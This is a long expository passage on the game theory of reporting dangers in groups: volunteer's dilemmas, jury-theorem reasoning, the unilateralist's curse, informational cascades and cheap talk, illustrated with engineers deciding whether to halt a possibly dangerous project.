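So far, delay has only postponed the benefit. With a dangerous fault, an accident may happen while everyone is waiting, and the group then fails. Suppose the engineers do not mind delay in itself, but each month there is some chance of an accident that makes any later action useless. The derivation is the same, with the monthly risk in place of the discount rate. The accident comes before anyone acts in 19% of pairs, 13% of groups of five and 8% of groups of ten. When members had only one chance to act, the failure rates were 25%, 20% and 14%.

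These percentages are the same whether the monthly risk is high or low. If the risk doubles, the engineers wait half as long, and the two changes cancel out. The percentages also stay the same if the risk grows with time, as long as everyone knows how it will grow and an accident is certain to happen eventually if nobody acts. The engineers then wait longer while the risk is low and act faster as it rises. A danger that builds slowly gives them more time, but they use it to wait for each other. If they underestimate how fast the risk is growing, they will wait longer than they would if they knew the true rate, and an accident will more often happen before anyone acts.

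A fault can also do steady damage while people wait. If each engineer in the pair loses a tenth of the benefit every month until someone acts, an engineer with a cost of 0.5 waits about 1 month instead of 3, and one with a cost of 0.8 waits about 6 months instead of 24. Battaglini and Palfrey analyse losses that grow exponentially from one period to the next. Such losses make members more willing to act, but even a very large future loss does not guarantee that anyone acts in a given period, because each member still hopes that another will.

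Now suppose the damage will happen on a known date. If engineers lose nothing by delaying until then, none of them gains by acting early, and each may be spared the cost if a colleague acts first. They all wait until the last moment, when they have a single chance to act, so a pair fails to act 25% of the time. Failure is less likely if they lose something by waiting. With a date three months away and a discount rate of 10% a month, engineers with costs below about 0.5 act before the last moment. An engineer who is still waiting then knows that her colleague's cost is above 0.5, so she has less reason to expect her colleague to act. She therefore acts at the last moment if her own cost is below 0.67, and the chance that neither acts falls to 11%.

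An organisation may set a different kind of deadline, after which a manager picks someone at random. Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, studies this rule for two people. Suppose each engineer loses 1 for every day of waiting and 20 if she acts. If she waits for the draw, she has a one-in-two chance of having to act, so her expected loss from acting falls by 10. That equals the loss from ten days of waiting, so she will never volunteer in the last ten days. If she would lose 50 by acting, the draw saves her 25 on average, and with a deadline of 15 days she will not volunteer at all.

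Under this rule, people can also gain by not finding out their cost of acting. Suppose an engineer knows only that her cost is equally likely to be 20 or 50, and her colleague can see that she has not found out which. Her expected cost is 35, so the draw saves her 17.5 on average, and she will wait the full 15 days. A colleague who has learned that his own cost is 20 will then act immediately, because by waiting for the draw he would lose 15 from the delay and an average of 10 from the draw. Morath finds equilibria in which only one of the two learns his cost if the deadline is short enough. If the deadline is long, both do better by learning their costs.

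### Who acts first

The member with the lowest cost acts first only if everybody loses equally from waiting. If benefits differ too, a member's decision depends on her cost as a fraction of her own benefit. Suppose one engineer has a cost of 20 and a benefit of 25, while her colleague has a cost of 40 and a benefit of 100. Her ratio is then 0.8 and his is 0.4. If each knows only that the other's ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she is prepared to wait two years, but he acts after about a month and a half. The pair therefore bears a cost of 40, although she could have acted at a cost of 20. The person with the most to lose from a fault may therefore report it even when a colleague could do so at a much lower cost.

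In other equilibria, waiting times have little to do with costs. Bulow explains in lecture notes on the war of attrition that one player may give in immediately while the other never does. If everyone expects a particular engineer never to act, her colleagues have no reason to wait for her. An engineer known for stubbornness can benefit from this even if acting would cost her very little.

Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, show that when all members know each other's costs and benefits and the game has no end date, there is an equilibrium for each member in which that member acts at once and the others wait. They argue that with an end date, only one of these equilibria remains.

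Suppose three engineers, Ann, Ben and Carla, each lose 10 a month from a fault until it is repaired or the project ends in 12 months. Halting the work to repair it would cost Ann 20, Ben 35 and Carla 50. Late in the project, each engineer's remaining losses are smaller than the cost of halting, so Carla will not act after month 7, Ben after month 8.5, or Ann after month 10.

If nobody has acted by month 8.5, Ann knows that no one else will, so she acts. Ben can foresee this. From month 5 onward, he would lose less than 35 by waiting for her, so he does not act, and Carla has even more reason to wait. Ann therefore knows that no one else will act from month 5 onward, so she would act in month 5. Repeating the argument moves the date earlier until it reaches the present, so Ann acts today.

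In general, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost acts at once if the members are otherwise alike. If they differ only in impatience, the most impatient member acts. If they differ only in how long they will enjoy the benefit, the one who will enjoy it longest acts. Bilodeau and Slivinski give the example of a university department in which a professor close to retirement is less likely to volunteer as chair than a junior colleague. Who would do the job best doesn't matter as long as each person would rather let anyone else do it than do it herself. Because the argument works for any end date, however distant, Bilodeau and Slivinski consider the same person the most plausible volunteer even when there is no end date.

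The argument requires Ann to know that Ben's cost is higher than hers, and Ben to know that she knows. If she thinks his cost might be lower, she has a reason to wait, and the delay returns. The argument also assumes that people reason backward through many steps. It is most convincing for a small team in which one person obviously has the most to gain from a repair.

### When several members must join

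A project head who ignores a single concern may respond to several. Battaglini and Palfrey also analyse this case, in which at least m of the n members must join before anyone benefits. A member who joins immediately bears the personal loss from doing so and cannot recover it, whether or not enough others follow.

When m is more than 1, the effort can stop for good. Suppose the project head will listen to two engineers, and after several weeks nobody has spoken. The engineers now know that their colleagues have a fair amount to lose by speaking. Whoever speaks first is certain to take that loss and depends on a second person who may never come forward. Once the engineers are pessimistic enough, nobody speaks, and since nothing new happens to change their minds, nobody speaks later either. The effort can also stop after some people have spoken, in which case they have taken the loss for nothing.

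If some members' costs might exceed the benefit, the effort has a positive chance of stalling in every equilibrium. Even if every member would be willing to act as the last person needed, the effort may stall in some equilibrium when the benefit is less than twice the highest possible cost. Making members more patient does not remove this risk.

In very large groups, the outcome is either immediate success or failure. With costs between 0 and 1 and a benefit of 1, m of n members will join at once only if the cutoff is at least about m/n. A member at the cutoff joins only if her chance of being pivotal, meaning that exactly m − 1 others join, is at least as large as her cost. That chance is never much above 0.4/√m, so m/n can be at most about 0.4/√m, and m at most about (0.4n)^(2/3). This limit is about 54 people in a group of 1,000, or 5%, and about 5,400 in a group of a million, or 0.5%.

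Battaglini and Palfrey prove that if the required number of members grows more slowly than n^(2/3), where n is the size of the group, there are equilibria in which a large group succeeds immediately with near certainty. If it grows faster, everyone's expected payoff approaches zero in every equilibrium as the group grows. A rule that requires complaints from any fixed share of members, even 1%, will therefore fail once the group is large enough. The earlier result matters more for a team of five or fifty, which may succeed at once, succeed late or stall.

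A deadline meant to stop members from putting off the decision can leave no one participating. This happens in a large enough group when the rule requires a fixed share of members and the number of periods is fixed. Each member has a negligible chance of being pivotal, and with few periods left, joining early does little to bring others in.

These results assume that a member's cost does not depend on how many others have joined. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models protesters who join at different times while a government chooses when to punish them. Once the protest is large enough, its size protects those who join, and punishment no longer deters them. Similarly, the first few engineers to complain may make it safer for others to follow. This would help a large effort continue, but it would not solve the first person's problem.

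### What people do when waiting is free

In the bonus experiment, Bergstrom and colleagues used timing to find out why people volunteer. Everyone had 30 seconds to offer to help the unlucky member. Before the clock started, subjects could tick a box to volunteer at the first possible instant. Once it started, they could press a button at any time or ask the computer to volunteer them at the last moment. The computer broke ties for first place at random. Nobody learned during the 30 seconds whether someone else had volunteered. Each subject played 13 rounds in changing groups, with between one and seven potential helpers.

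Delay did not reduce the help that the unlucky member received, so a subject who preferred someone else to pay had good reason to wait until the last moment. Bergstrom and colleagues therefore classified subjects who volunteered at the first instant as wanting to be the one to help, and subjects who refused when they were the only potential helper as unwilling to help at all. In the table, "last resort" means willing to help if nobody else will.

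| Cost, and whether the room learned the helper's name | Wanted to be the one to help | Last resort | Volunteered at an intermediate time | Would not help even when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, anonymous | 22% | 38% | 19% | 21% |
| $1, named | 36% | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| $4, anonymous | 15% | 33% | 12% | 40% |
| $4, named | 19% | 23% | 16% | 42% |

(The paper prints 15% for the last-resort share in the anonymous $4 version, but its other figures imply about 33%.)

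Recognition made many more people eager to help when helping cost $1, but had little effect at $4. It did not noticeably reduce the share of people who refused at either cost. When people stand to lose a lot by reporting a fault, praise may therefore persuade few of those who would otherwise refuse.

The share who volunteered at the first instant did not change significantly with group size. In the anonymous $4 version, 40% refused when they were the only potential helper and 55% when there were seven. If people chose independently, the chance that nobody helped would fall from 40% to under 2%.

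Some of the early volunteers may have been less eager than they seemed. After each round, the experimenters asked volunteers whether, if there was a tie, they would rather be the one to pay or have the other person pay. In three of the four versions, more than three-quarters of those who had volunteered at the first instant wanted to pay. In the $4 version with names announced, only about half did. The others may have felt that volunteering immediately was right, or would look best, while hoping that someone else would end up paying.

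Eager volunteers would shorten the waits in the model. Suppose each engineer has a 15% chance of wanting to be the one who acts, and otherwise has a cost between 0 and 1 as before. An eager engineer acts immediately, so if nobody does, everyone knows that no one is eager, and the waiting game begins. With a discount rate of 10% a month, the average delay falls from 5 months to 3.6 in a pair, and from 2 months to 0.9 in a group of five.

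Willing members also act sooner when their colleagues might never act, because someone else is less likely to do it for them. If each engineer in a pair has a 40% chance of being unwilling, a willing engineer with a cost of 0.5 waits about 1.5 months instead of 3. But in 16% of pairs both engineers are unwilling, so nobody ever acts.

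## When each member sees different evidence of danger

In the earlier sections, every engineer knew that the fault was real and was unsure only about who would deal with it. Often the engineers are also unsure whether there is a fault, and each has seen different evidence.

To study this problem alone, suppose that each outcome, whether a stop or a dangerous project that continues, would hurt all five engineers equally, and that whoever halts the project suffers no extra loss. The engineers then share one stop threshold, K/H.

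### One warning among five

Before anyone runs a test, the project has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each engineer then runs her own test, which gives a warning with probability 80% if the project is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. The tests err independently of one another.

Suppose an engineer sees a warning and knows nothing else. The chance of a dangerous project and a warning was 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the chance of a safe project and a warning was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The engineer's probability of danger is therefore 0.08/0.17, or 47%.

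Someone who could see all five results would usually reach a very different figure. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. Each warning multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each clean result multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9. One warning and four clean results give odds of (1/9) × 8 × (2/9)^4, or a probability of danger of about 0.2%.

| Warnings among five tests | Probability of danger | How often this happens if the project is safe | How often this happens if it is dangerous |
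|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 59% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.05% | 41% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.001% | 33% |

If anyone who sees a warning halts the project, a safe project continues only when all five tests are clean. The team therefore halts a safe project 41% of the time, usually because of a single false warning, but it almost never lets a dangerous project continue. This rule makes sense only if the engineers would want to stop at a 0.2% probability of danger.

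### Why an engineer might ignore her own warning

Suppose each engineer loses 1 if the project is stopped and 100 if a dangerous project goes ahead, so each prefers to stop when the probability of danger is above 1%. An engineer working alone would halt the project even after a clean test, because the probability of danger would still be 2.4%. But each engineer on this team has four colleagues who have run their own tests and can also halt the project.

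Suppose the five agree that anyone who sees a warning will stop the project, and one of them sees a warning. If a colleague has seen one too, the project will stop whatever she does. Her choice changes the outcome only if nobody else stops the project. She doesn't know her colleagues' results, but under the agreement she can infer that in this case the other four tests were clean. With one warning in five tests, the probability of danger is 0.2%. This is below her threshold, so she does better to let the project continue.

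Every engineer with a warning can reason the same way, so "everyone stops on a warning" is not an equilibrium. Ignoring all warnings is not an equilibrium either, because if her colleagues never stopped, she would learn nothing from their silence and would be back at 47%.

Between these extremes there is an equilibrium in which an engineer who sees a warning halts the project with some probability s. Each colleague then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.8s if the project is dangerous and 1 − 0.1s if it is safe. An engineer with a warning is indifferent when the odds of danger, given that all four colleagues are silent, equal the odds at her threshold:

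(1/9) × 8 × [(1 − 0.8s)/(1 − 0.1s)]^4 = 1/99.

This gives s = 0.88. The team now halts a safe project 37% of the time instead of 41%, and lets a dangerous one continue 0.23% of the time instead of 0.03%.

Austen-Smith and Banks introduced this kind of reasoning into the theory of voting in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996). Condorcet's theorem holds that a majority is more likely than any one person to pick the better of two options. Most proofs assumed that people vote as their own evidence suggests. Austen-Smith and Banks found that voting this way may not be an equilibrium, even when all voters want the same outcome.

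### Unanimous juries

Jurors who must be unanimous to convict are in the same position as the engineers. Any one juror can block a conviction, just as any one engineer can halt the project, and a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt is like an engineer who has seen a warning. Her vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests that their evidence pointed to guilt. She may therefore vote to convict despite her own doubts.

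*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that when jurors reason in this way, a unanimity rule can make it likely both that they convict an innocent defendant and that they acquit a guilty one. A larger jury may convict an innocent defendant more often. Many people instead expect the rule to protect the innocent but acquit more of the guilty. For the engineers, convicting the innocent corresponds to continuing with a dangerous project. The table shows what happens in the warning example as the team grows, with a threshold of 1%.

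| Engineers | Chance of halting after a warning | Safe project halted | Dangerous project continues | Average loss per engineer | Average loss if they pool all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 27% | 0.80% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 88% | 37% | 0.23% | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 53% | 42% | 0.40% | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 6% | 47% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 0.10 |

Both errors are more common with a hundred engineers than with five, although the larger team has run twenty times as many tests. If the hundred engineers pooled their results, they would almost never make a mistake (last column). Their average loss of 0.10 would come just from stopping the one project in ten that is dangerous.

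People do sometimes vote against their own evidence in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports on groups of three and six who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained these individual votes well but was less successful at predicting the groups' decisions.

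The engineers would not be better off if they simply obeyed their warnings instead of reasoning strategically about them. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, explains why. When people share the same goals, a change that benefits one of them benefits all of them. No member can therefore gain by departing from the plan that gives the team its highest possible payoff, because the team would gain too and the plan would not have been the best.

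The argument also works if all members must follow the same rule. Suppose one engineer could gain by departing from the best such rule. If every engineer departed in that way with a tiny probability, the team would gain when only one did so, and two or more would do so too rarely to cancel the gain. The changed rule would then be better than the best one, which is impossible, so the best symmetric rule must be an equilibrium. In the example, the average loss is 0.455 when each engineer halts after 88% of warnings, compared with 0.472 when everyone halts after every warning.

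An asymmetric plan can lower the average loss further, to 0.42. Under this plan, the five agree that only three particular engineers will respond to warnings, and all five have reason to keep to the agreement. An excluded engineer who sees a warning knows that her response matters only if those three engineers' tests were clean, and in that case the probability of danger is just below 1%.

### The unilateralist's curse

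Bostrom and colleagues study people who act on their own judgement without any of this reasoning. In their model, each agent's estimate of an initiative's value equals the true value plus a random error, and anyone with a positive estimate can launch the initiative alone. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin. Many others could have brought rabbits to Australia before him, but he imported a couple of dozen in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

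The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

The curse works in reverse when any member can veto an initiative. The most pessimistic member then decides for the group, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, and some vetoes may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. An engineer who can halt a project alone has a veto, so the curse leads to too many stops. If any of the same five engineers could instead launch the project alone after a clean test, a dangerous project would go ahead 67% of the time. The group can thus be far too cautious or far too reckless, depending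 on which step one member can take alone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone, to the point where the group as a whole has no bias. They suggest three ways to follow it. Members can share their evidence and reasoning. Each member can also allow for their choice mattering only when the others disagree, as a sensible bidder in an auction bids below her own estimate of the item's value. Or members can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group or to one of its members.

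To compare these in the warning example, suppose each engineer now loses 10 if the project stops, so the threshold is 10%. An engineer who trusts only her own test will stop after a warning and continue after a clean result.

| How the engineers decide | Safe project halted | Dangerous project continues | Average loss per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own test | 41% | 0.03% | 4.7 |
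| Each allows for being pivotal | 25% | 5.6% | 3.7 |
| One engineer decides for all | 10% | 20% | 3.7 |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 5.8% | 1.6 |

Letting one engineer decide ignores four of the five tests, but it works as well as pivotal reasoning and is much easier. Similarly, in a five-agent simulation by Bostrom and colleagues, letting the tallest person decide does nearly as well as using an optimal cautious threshold. A majority vote does better than either and comes close to how agents would do if they knew the true value.

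Majority voting works well here because, at a threshold of 10%, three warnings are just enough to justify stopping the project. At a threshold of 1%, two warnings are enough. A majority vote would then let too many dangerous projects continue, and the average loss would be 0.68, compared with 0.47 when anyone with a warning halts the project. The engineers should instead stop the project when two of them vote to stop.

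Requiring the right number of votes also gives the engineers a reason to vote honestly. If two votes are enough to stop the project, an engineer's vote changes the outcome only when exactly one colleague has voted to stop. If her own test also gave a warning, there are two warnings and the probability of danger is 7%, so she votes to stop. If her test was clean, there is only one warning and the probability is 0.2%, so she votes to continue.

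Groups that cannot hold a vote could follow existing laws or customs, or each member could imagine how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. An imagined vote is less reliable, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

The most serious objection to the principle is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm, and the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than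 the failures, and that other pressures may have kept people from acting, so that the curse brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level.

Free riding is one such pressure. If the threshold is again 1% and an engineer who halts the project also loses 1 personally, in equilibrium she halts after 73% of warnings instead of 88%, and a dangerous project continues 1.2% of the time instead of 0.23%. If engineers would otherwise halt after every warning, a little reluctance brings them closer to the best rate of 88%. But if they already allow for being pivotal, the same reluctance makes them halt too rarely. Whether a team needs more conformity therefore depends on how reluctant its members already are.

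### When pivotal reasoning goes wrong

Pivotal reasoning reduces false alarms but does not remove the curse, because the engineers still can't combine their evidence. It can also do great damage when people are wrong about what the others will do. Suppose each of the five engineers believes the other four will stop on any warning. Each then ignores her own warning, and nobody ever stops a dangerous project. With a threshold of 1%, the average loss is 10, about twenty times what it would be if they all acted on their warnings.

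An engineer also needs to know how many of her colleagues have run a test. If all four have and they stay silent after her warning, the probability of danger is 0.2%. If only two have, the silence of the other two is not evidence of safety, and the probability is about 4%. At a threshold of 1%, she should stop the project only in the second case.

The evidence must also come from separate sources. If all five engineers read the same instrument, they all see the same warning, and it still implies a 47% chance of danger. An engineer would then be wrong to take reassurance from her colleagues' silence. But the curse is no longer a concern, because five people reading one instrument halt a safe project only 10% of the time.

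McLennan's result still holds when members' evidence is connected in this way, because it depends only on their shared goals. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, apply it to juries whose evidence may be connected in any way. They show that if jurors have strategies that don't depend on the jury's size and make the probability of a correct verdict approach one as the jury grows, then that probability also approaches one in some equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee that the jurors will find that equilibrium.

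### How silence misleads

When people decide one after another, the later ones can learn from the earlier ones. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the engineers speak in turn at a meeting. Each can stop the project, and each acts on her own test and what she has seen the others do. The first engineer stops the project if she has a warning. If she stays silent, the second knows that the first test was clean. If the second has a warning herself, she puts the danger at 16% and stops the project.

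If the second engineer stays silent too, the third knows that the first two tests were clean. Even if her own test warns of danger, she puts the probability of danger at only 4%, so she lets the project continue whatever her test shows. The fourth engineer can foresee this, so she learns nothing from the third's silence and is in the same position, as is the fifth. In what economists call an informational cascade, earlier choices outweigh anything one person could have seen, so everyone who follows ignores her own evidence and the group stops learning.

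Even if the last three engineers all saw warnings, which would make the probability of danger 74%, nobody speaks up and the project continues. A manager who assumes that five silent engineers mean five clean tests will estimate the probability at 0.006%. But their silence is evidence of only two clean tests, which put the probability at 0.5%, about ninety times as high.

A unanimous group can therefore be less reassuring than it looks. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses this for judges who may have come under someone's control. If judges vote honestly on independent evidence, each additional vote to convict makes guilt more likely. But a controlled panel would also vote unanimously, so it can be wise to distrust a unanimous verdict. The paper gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges wanted to convict.

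In 1968, the social psychologists Latané and Darley tested how people react to each other's calm by asking students to fill in a questionnaire and then letting smoke into the room through a vent. According to a summary quoted in Grace's (2021) essay on how groups respond to risk, students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it 10% of the time. When three real subjects sat together, five of the eight groups did not report it, even when the smoke made them cough.

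If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would do so in 98% of groups. In fact, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). Groups were therefore less likely to report the smoke than one person alone, unlike in the Copenhagen experiment. There, everyone could see that the victim was losing money, while the students in the smoke-filled room had to decide whether anything was wrong.

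Latané and Darley argue that people are less likely to see something as dangerous when those around them seem relaxed. Students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. They thought it might be steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. Most claimed to have paid little attention to the others. Free riding cannot easily explain why so few reported the smoke when they sat with the actors, because a student who has watched two people ignore it for several minutes has little reason to expect either to report it.

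Grace considers several other explanations. People may recognise the danger but be ashamed to look frightened, in which case anyone who acts bears the embarrassment personally. They may dislike standing out for any reason, and would find it just as hard to leave the room if banknotes were falling outside the window. Or they may feel that walking out amounts to asking the others to follow, which would be humiliating if nobody did.

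Grace suggests imagining someone who says, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person". Saying this should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, but easier if they are worried about seeming to give orders. She guesses that it would help, but does not claim that this thought experiment settles the matter.

She also asks whether the groups were biased at all. Three doubtful people have more evidence between them than one, so perhaps they should be slower to react. People who are alone may also be too nervous. This is a reasonable defence of the student with the two actors, because the student had no way of knowing that their calm was false. It is less convincing for the three real subjects. If each was waiting for the others to react, their calm carried little information, and each was treating the others' hesitation as evidence of safety.

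In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, subjects heard someone in another room having what sounded like a seizure. Those who thought they alone could hear it were more likely to help than those who thought others could hear it too, and on average they reacted in less than a third of the time. The subjects could not see each other, so calm faces could not have misled them, and free riding fits this case better. Grace is reluctant to accept two theories for such similar results, but a real emergency can easily involve both problems.

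Outside the laboratory, people usually talk. Grace describes how one person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each remark reveals a little evidence and makes the next remark easier. She suggests letting people discuss a worry with one other person before they face a large group. For the engineers, this would mean collecting each test result before anyone hears what the others think, which would prevent a cascade.

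### Pooling evidence or stopping first

With a threshold of 1%, five engineers who pool their results before deciding have an average loss of 0.24. If each can halt the project but they cannot compare results, the average loss is 0.45. As long as they have the same goals, nobody has a reason to lie about her test, because a lie could only lead the team to a decision she would like less. When some members will accept more danger than others, they can have a reason to lie.

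Pooling takes time, however, and a dangerous project may cause an accident while the engineers confer. Let d be the chance that a dangerous project does so. Each engineer loses 100 if there is an accident during this delay. If there isn't, the average loss from a dangerous project under pooling is about 1.7. Since one project in ten is dangerous, delay adds about 9.8 × d to the average loss. Pooling is better than letting any one engineer stop the project only if d is below about 2%. If the loss from a stop is 10 instead of 1, false alarms do more harm, and pooling is better as long as d is below about 25%.

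If a pause causes a much smaller loss than a full stop, the engineers can get most of the benefit of both acting immediately and comparing results. Anyone who sees a warning pauses the work, and the team then compares results and stops the project if there are two or more warnings. They will pause 47% of the time. With a threshold of 1%, the average loss is 0.24 plus 0.47 times the loss from a pause. This is less than the 0.45 they would lose without comparing results if the loss from a pause is less than about 46% of the loss from a full stop. If each pause causes a loss of 0.1, the average loss is 0.29, and no accident can happen while they compare results.

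Members sometimes cannot share all their evidence. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the people who could act may not know who the others are, that the evidence may be dangerous to spread, and that people often still disagree after a full discussion. The voting rule may also affect how much people say. Feddersen tells Chen in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that requiring unanimity does not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

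### Who looks for evidence

The engineers have so far received their test results for free. In practice someone has to spend a weekend running the test, and if the team shares its results, everybody benefits from her work. Suppose that a stop costs each engineer 10 and that they pool whatever results they have. Each test reduces the average loss per engineer as follows:

| Tests run | Average loss per engineer | Benefit of the latest test to each engineer | Benefit to all five |
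|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If running a test costs an engineer 2, the team gains from the first four tests. But each engineer compares the cost only with her own benefit, so she will run a test only if she expects nobody else to. The engineers therefore face a second volunteer's dilemma, over who will test for danger. Even if they solve it, they will run one test when they should run four, and a dangerous project will continue 20% of the time instead of 3%.

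In these examples a test always gives a result, but a search for evidence may find nothing. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* analyses people who choose how hard to search for a conclusive fact and tell their contacts if they find it. Someone with more contacts searches less, because one of them may find the fact and tell her. Whether having more contacts makes up for her searching less depends on how the chance of finding the fact changes with effort.

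Let ψ(x) be the chance that a person finds the fact with effort x, and let c(x) be the cost of that effort. A person who has searched up to x without success will find the fact with a little more effort at the rate ψ′(x)/(1 − ψ(x)). Dividing this by the marginal cost, c′(x), gives h(x), the return on searching further. If π is the chance that she learns the fact from any source, and v is what knowing it is worth to her, then in equilibrium

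h(x) × (1 − π) × v = 1.

When she gains contacts, effort x falls. If the fact is easy to find, searchers who find it usually do so early, so h is higher at low effort. For the equation to hold, 1 − π must then fall, which means she becomes more likely to learn the fact. If the fact is hard to find, most of the progress comes after long effort, so h is lower at low effort. Then 1 − π must rise, and she becomes less likely to learn the fact.

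The same reasoning suggests that better communication will help a safety team notice an alarm that anyone could find in the logs. But if finding a fault takes months of work, better communication may lead each engineer to do less of that work because she expects to hear the result from someone else, and the team may become less likely to find the fault.

The model also predicts that people search less when their minds are nearly made up. A fact is most valuable to someone who is nearly indifferent between two choices, because it is most likely to change her decision. When opinions become more extreme, people search less on average, and fewer of them learn the truth. An engineer has little reason to run another test if she would stop the project on the slightest suspicion, or if she would continue almost regardless of the result.

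## When members disagree about how much danger to accept

Engineers who would stop a project at the same level of danger have no reason to mislead each other about what they have seen. But if an engineer accepts less danger than the manager who makes the decision, she may want to exaggerate the danger. A manager who expects this may ignore her even when she is right.

### What moves the stop threshold

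A person's stop threshold is K/H, the loss from a stop divided by the harm if a dangerous project continues. Only the ratio matters, so a person who would lose ten times as much as a colleague from either a stop or an accident has the same threshold.

For example, an engineer who works beside the machine might lose 1 from a stop and 100 from an accident, so her threshold is 1%. A bonus of 4 for finishing on time raises her loss from a stop to 5 and her threshold to about 5%. A contractor who works elsewhere would lose only the bonus from either a stop or an accident, so K = H = 4 and he prefers to continue until he is certain of danger.

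Ownership affects both losses. Suppose the project is worth 10 to the company and an accident would cost it 50. A manager who owns a tenth of the company and works far from the site loses 1 from a stop (K) and 5 from an accident (H), so his threshold is 20%. Doubling his shares would not change this, because K and H would both double. But if the company would go bankrupt after losing 20, its shareholders can lose at most 20 in total. The manager's H is then only 2, and his threshold rises to 50%.

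Values affect the threshold in the same way as money. If the manager counts a harm of 15 to the site's neighbours as if it were his own, his H rises from 5 to 20 and his threshold falls to 5%. If he also believes customers would lose 3 from a delay, and counts that too, his K rises to 4 and his threshold returns to 20%. Two people with the same pay and the same evidence can therefore disagree in good faith about whether to stop.

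### When free warnings fail

Suppose the engineer has a threshold of 1% (K = 1, H = 100) and the manager a threshold of 20% (K = 1, H = 5). Only the manager can stop the project, but he needs the engineer to judge the danger. Her estimate is always 0%, 7% or 74%. The manager cannot see it, but he knows how often each estimate occurs on two kinds of project.

| Engineer's estimate of danger | Frequency, Project A | Frequency, Project B | Engineer prefers to | Manager would prefer to |
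|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 80% | continue | continue |
| 7% | 25% | 15% | stop | continue |
| 74% | 5% | 5% | stop | stop |

The engineer can send a warning, which costs her nothing and which the manager cannot check. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Suppose the manager of Project A stops whenever the engineer warns him. She will warn him at 74%, but also at 7%, because a stop then spares her an expected harm of 7 at a loss of 1. When he receives a warning, the average probability of danger is therefore

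(0.25 × 7% + 0.05 × 74%) / 0.30 = 18%.

This is below his threshold, so he is better off ignoring the warning. Project A always continues, even when the danger is 74% and both would want to stop.

Both would gain if he could rely on the engineer to warn him only when her estimate was 74%. Her average loss would fall from 5.45 to 1.80, and his from 0.27 to 0.14. But if he trusted her promise to do this, she would gain by also warning him when her estimate was 7%, so he has no reason to trust it.

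On Project B, estimates of 7% are less common, so a warning implies a 24% probability of danger and the manager heeds it. He would have refused three-quarters of the resulting stops if he had known her estimate, but he prefers accepting them to missing the serious cases. Whether he heeds her warning when her estimate is 74% thus depends on how often she would have warned him about something less serious.

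Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the general case in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver with different preferences. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges her observation falls in. Here the ranges are "0%" and "7% or more". They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better when their preferences are closer, provided the two settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges.

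The ranges are easier to see when the manager chooses an amount. Suppose the project must close for repairs, and the best length for the manager is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 16 days. The engineer knows the best length but wants the repairs to last one day longer. If the manager believed her exact figures, she would add a day to each. He would then subtract a day, so she would add two, and soon he could learn nothing from her exact figures.

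She can still credibly tell him whether the best length is above or below 10 days. He then chooses the middle of the range she reports, which is 9 days if she says below and 13 if she says above. If the best length is exactly 10 days, she would like 11, which is equally far from 9 and 13. If it is shorter, she prefers 9, and if it is longer, she prefers 13, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted the repairs to last two or more days longer than he did, she could not credibly tell him anything.

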